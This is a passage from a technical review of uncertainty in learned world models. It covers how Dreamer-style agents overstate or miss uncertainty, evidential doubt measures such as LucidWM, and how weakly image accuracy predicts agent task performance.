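The encoder infers each latent state from the past and the current frame, and later frames cannot revise that state. Becker and Neumann give the example of a person who says there is a hamster in a box. The box opens and a cat jumps out. The sensible conclusion is that the person lied, but a model that cannot revise its earlier inference has to learn that hamsters sometimes turn into cats.

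A test of the idea used a simple simulated system with four state variables and 1,000 sequences of 50 steps. The true variance of each step was 0.01. A model trained with access to later observations recovered this value, while one trained under Dreamer's assumptions gave a much larger value. The test left out the deterministic summary that Dreamer also uses, so it doesn't show how large the effect is in a full agent.

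When Becker and Neumann corrected the exaggerated uncertainty in PlaNet and Dreamer by letting them use later frames in training, the agents performed worse. Becker and Neumann suggest that the exaggeration keeps an agent from trusting its model too much. A spread of predictions that helps training may therefore mislead a person who reads it as a set of probabilities.

### Rollouts that return to familiar states

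Researchers often isolate model ignorance by training several models and measuring how much they disagree, because the spread of one model's samples can't isolate it. *WIMLE* (Aghabozorgi, Moazeni and colleagues, 2026) applies the law of total variance to such a group. It attributes the variance between the models' average predictions to ignorance, and the variance within each model's samples, averaged over the models, to outcome uncertainty. Its models predict states and rewards, but the same calculation works for decoded pictures.

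Berger and colleagues found that this kind of disagreement can fail in long Dreamer rollouts. They trained agents on four simulated robot tasks, five times per task, and added five small networks that each predict the next latent state. From each training run they selected ten familiar starting states, where the networks agreed, and ten unfamiliar ones, where the networks disagreed. They then ran the model ten times from each state, for 50 steps each time, and compared the predicted body positions with the simulator's.

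The error in the body positions grew during rollouts from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states, but disagreement did not grow with it. Disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar states, and in those from unfamiliar states it began high but quickly fell to the same level. The researchers propose that the model draws rollouts towards states that were common in training, where the networks' predictions agree even though the real robot would be somewhere else. They found this pattern with both Gaussian and categorical latent states.

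The predicted rewards were also too high on average, probably because the familiar states came from a trained agent that performed well. For comparison, a model that predicts body positions directly, without images, became unstable when rolled out from an unfamiliar state, and its uncertainty stayed high, which at least gave a warning.

The evidence that familiar states attract the rollouts comes mainly from two-dimensional plots, and Berger and colleagues call it an observation, not a definitive finding. They also measured disagreement between networks, not the spread of samples from one network. But the result suggests that this drift may be hard to see in decoded frames. A rollout that has drifted to a familiar state will probably decode into a sharp, ordinary picture, because the decoder was trained on many such states.

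### Measuring doubt separately

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, separate the prediction from the amount of experience behind it. Their method, LucidWM, works with categorical latent states. For each variable, the network outputs an amount of evidence for every possible value. If the total evidence is S, the model's doubt is

u = 2 / (2 + S).

With S = 198 the doubt is 1%, and with S = 6 it is 25%, even if all the evidence favours the same value. An extra term in the loss lowers the evidence wherever the training data do not support it. By this measure, standard DreamerV3 has a doubt of 1% everywhere, because it mixes 1% of a uniform distribution into its predictions.

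To test whether the doubt value detects unfamiliar places, Wen and colleagues trained models in a maze with one room sealed, then opened the door to that room. Each score below is the probability that a frame from the new room has a higher doubt value than a familiar frame, so 0.5 is chance.

| World model | LucidWM doubt | Entropy of the prediction | KL between posterior and prior | Reconstruction error |
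|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.06 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.52 | no decoder |
| EMERALD | 0.96 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| OC-STORM | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.09 |

The last column matters most for blurred frames. The models nearly always reconstructed the new room more accurately than the familiar parts of the maze. Its walls had the same textures as the rest of the maze, so a person looking for blur would have thought it was the most familiar place. Treating low reconstruction error as a sign of a new place would not be reliable either, because a new room with unfamiliar textures would probably have a high error.

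In a second test, the researchers replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones. On DreamerV3, LucidWM's doubt rose by 30% to 133%, depending on the task, while the standard model's entropy rose by at most 14%. LucidWM also raised an alarm before each of 20 falls by a simulated robot, but entropy gave no warning before any of them.

The uncertainty of individual steps could still fall once a rollout returns to familiar states, as disagreement did for Berger and colleagues. Wen and colleagues therefore converted each step's uncertainty into a trust value and multiplied these values along the rollout. If trust is 0.95 at each of 15 steps, the product is 0.46, and later steps cannot raise it, even if their uncertainty is low. They removed the fifth of imagined steps with the lowest trust. Choosing which steps to remove by how far ahead they were predicted worked about as well overall,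 but among steps equally far ahead, using trust values still reduced the remaining error by up to 23%.

In one demonstration, an agent that turned back when its uncertainty stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps, while the same agent without this rule took 362. This was a single pair of runs in a dead end with repainted walls. The layout had not changed, so the uncertainty was a response to the unfamiliar appearance and not to a new obstacle. The method also requires training the model in a particular way. When the researchers applied the same formula to a standard DreamerV3, its score in the new room was only 0.24.

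*World Models That Know When They Don't Know* adds a small network to a video generator to estimate confidence from the latent states while the model produces the video. *How Confident are Video Models?* estimates uncertainty about the outcome separately from the model's ignorance, and reports that its estimate of total uncertainty is higher on tasks where the videos are less accurate.

### Image accuracy and task performance

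A blurred frame may matter little if the agent still acts well. In *Models, Pixels, and Rewards*, Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues (2020) trained two designs of world model at several sizes and used each model to plan actions on seven simulated control tasks. They then calculated the correlation between image error and the agent's score. A correlation near −1 means that models with more accurate images scored higher.

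| Task | Model that predicts from frame to frame | Model that predicts latent states |
|---|---|---|
| Running cheetah | −0.96 | −0.92 |
| Swinging up a pole | −0.94 | −0.74 |
| Balancing a pole | −0.93 | −0.81 |
| Walking | −0.72 | −0.26 |
| Reaching a target | −0.36 | −0.88 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | −0.08 | −0.03 |
| Catching a ball in a cup | 0.08 | −0.03 |

Image accuracy was a good guide to a model's score on the first three tasks but useless on the last two. On the ball-catching task, this is because nearly all the models scored close to the maximum. That does not explain the finger task, where the first design's scores averaged 185 out of 1,000 and varied considerably. Reward prediction error was an even less consistent guide, and on some tasks models with larger errors scored higher.

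The correlations do not prove that better images caused better scores, since a larger network may improve both. Each agent also collected its own training data, so a model could score well by leading the agent to useful experiences. When all the models trained on the same data, those that predicted images still did better on most tasks than one that predicted only rewards. On the cheetah task, the image-predicting models scored between 282 and 503, while the reward-only model scored 217. The study covered only agents that plan with the model, not agents like Dreamer that learn a policy from it.

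More recent work distinguishes accurate images from attractive ones. In *World-in-World*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave agents video generators to help them explore simulated houses and identify partly hidden objects. The agents succeeded in 50.3% of cases without a world model and in 58.3% with Wan2.1, a generator with 14 billion parameters. Training Wan2.1 on examples with actions raised the success rate to 62.6%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator given the same kind of training, the rate was 61.0%, higher than with the much larger Wan2.1 before that training.

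Task success rose with the similarity between predicted and real frames, measured as 1 − LPIPS. Zhang and colleagues interpret this similarity as a sign of how well the generator follows actions. But LPIPS also penalises blur, so the result does not show that sharpness is irrelevant. Good scores for visual appeal did not guarantee success, and *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) likewise reports that some world models with high visual quality had almost no success when used with physical robots.

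Low pixel error is not sufficient for realistic control either. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) compares image generators that stand in for a camera. Removing the random latent input reduced the MSE by a factor of 3 to 21, but the controllers that used the images hardly behaved more realistically. On a braking task, their paths deviated from the real ones by 5.28% without the random input and 5.26% with it. Adding a loss on their actions brought the controllers' behaviour closer to reality.

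An agent can also do well with poor predictions. *Understanding the limits of latent world models* (2026) found that some agents earned high rewards even though their latent rollouts became inaccurate within a few steps. On two tasks, replacing the agents' trained controllers with a planner that relied on the predicted latent states sharply reduced the rewards. The trained controllers had been compensating for the inaccurate predictions.

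Researchers who use a world model to evaluate robots can compare its outcomes with real ones. *Physical Canvas* (2026) does this for three robot control policies on four tasks, with three batches of 20 scenes for each combination of policy and task. Training the world model with additional information about the physical state raised the average correlation between simulated and real success rates from 0.60 to 0.89. Some measures of image reconstruction improved and others got worse, so researchers would not have detected the gain from those measures.
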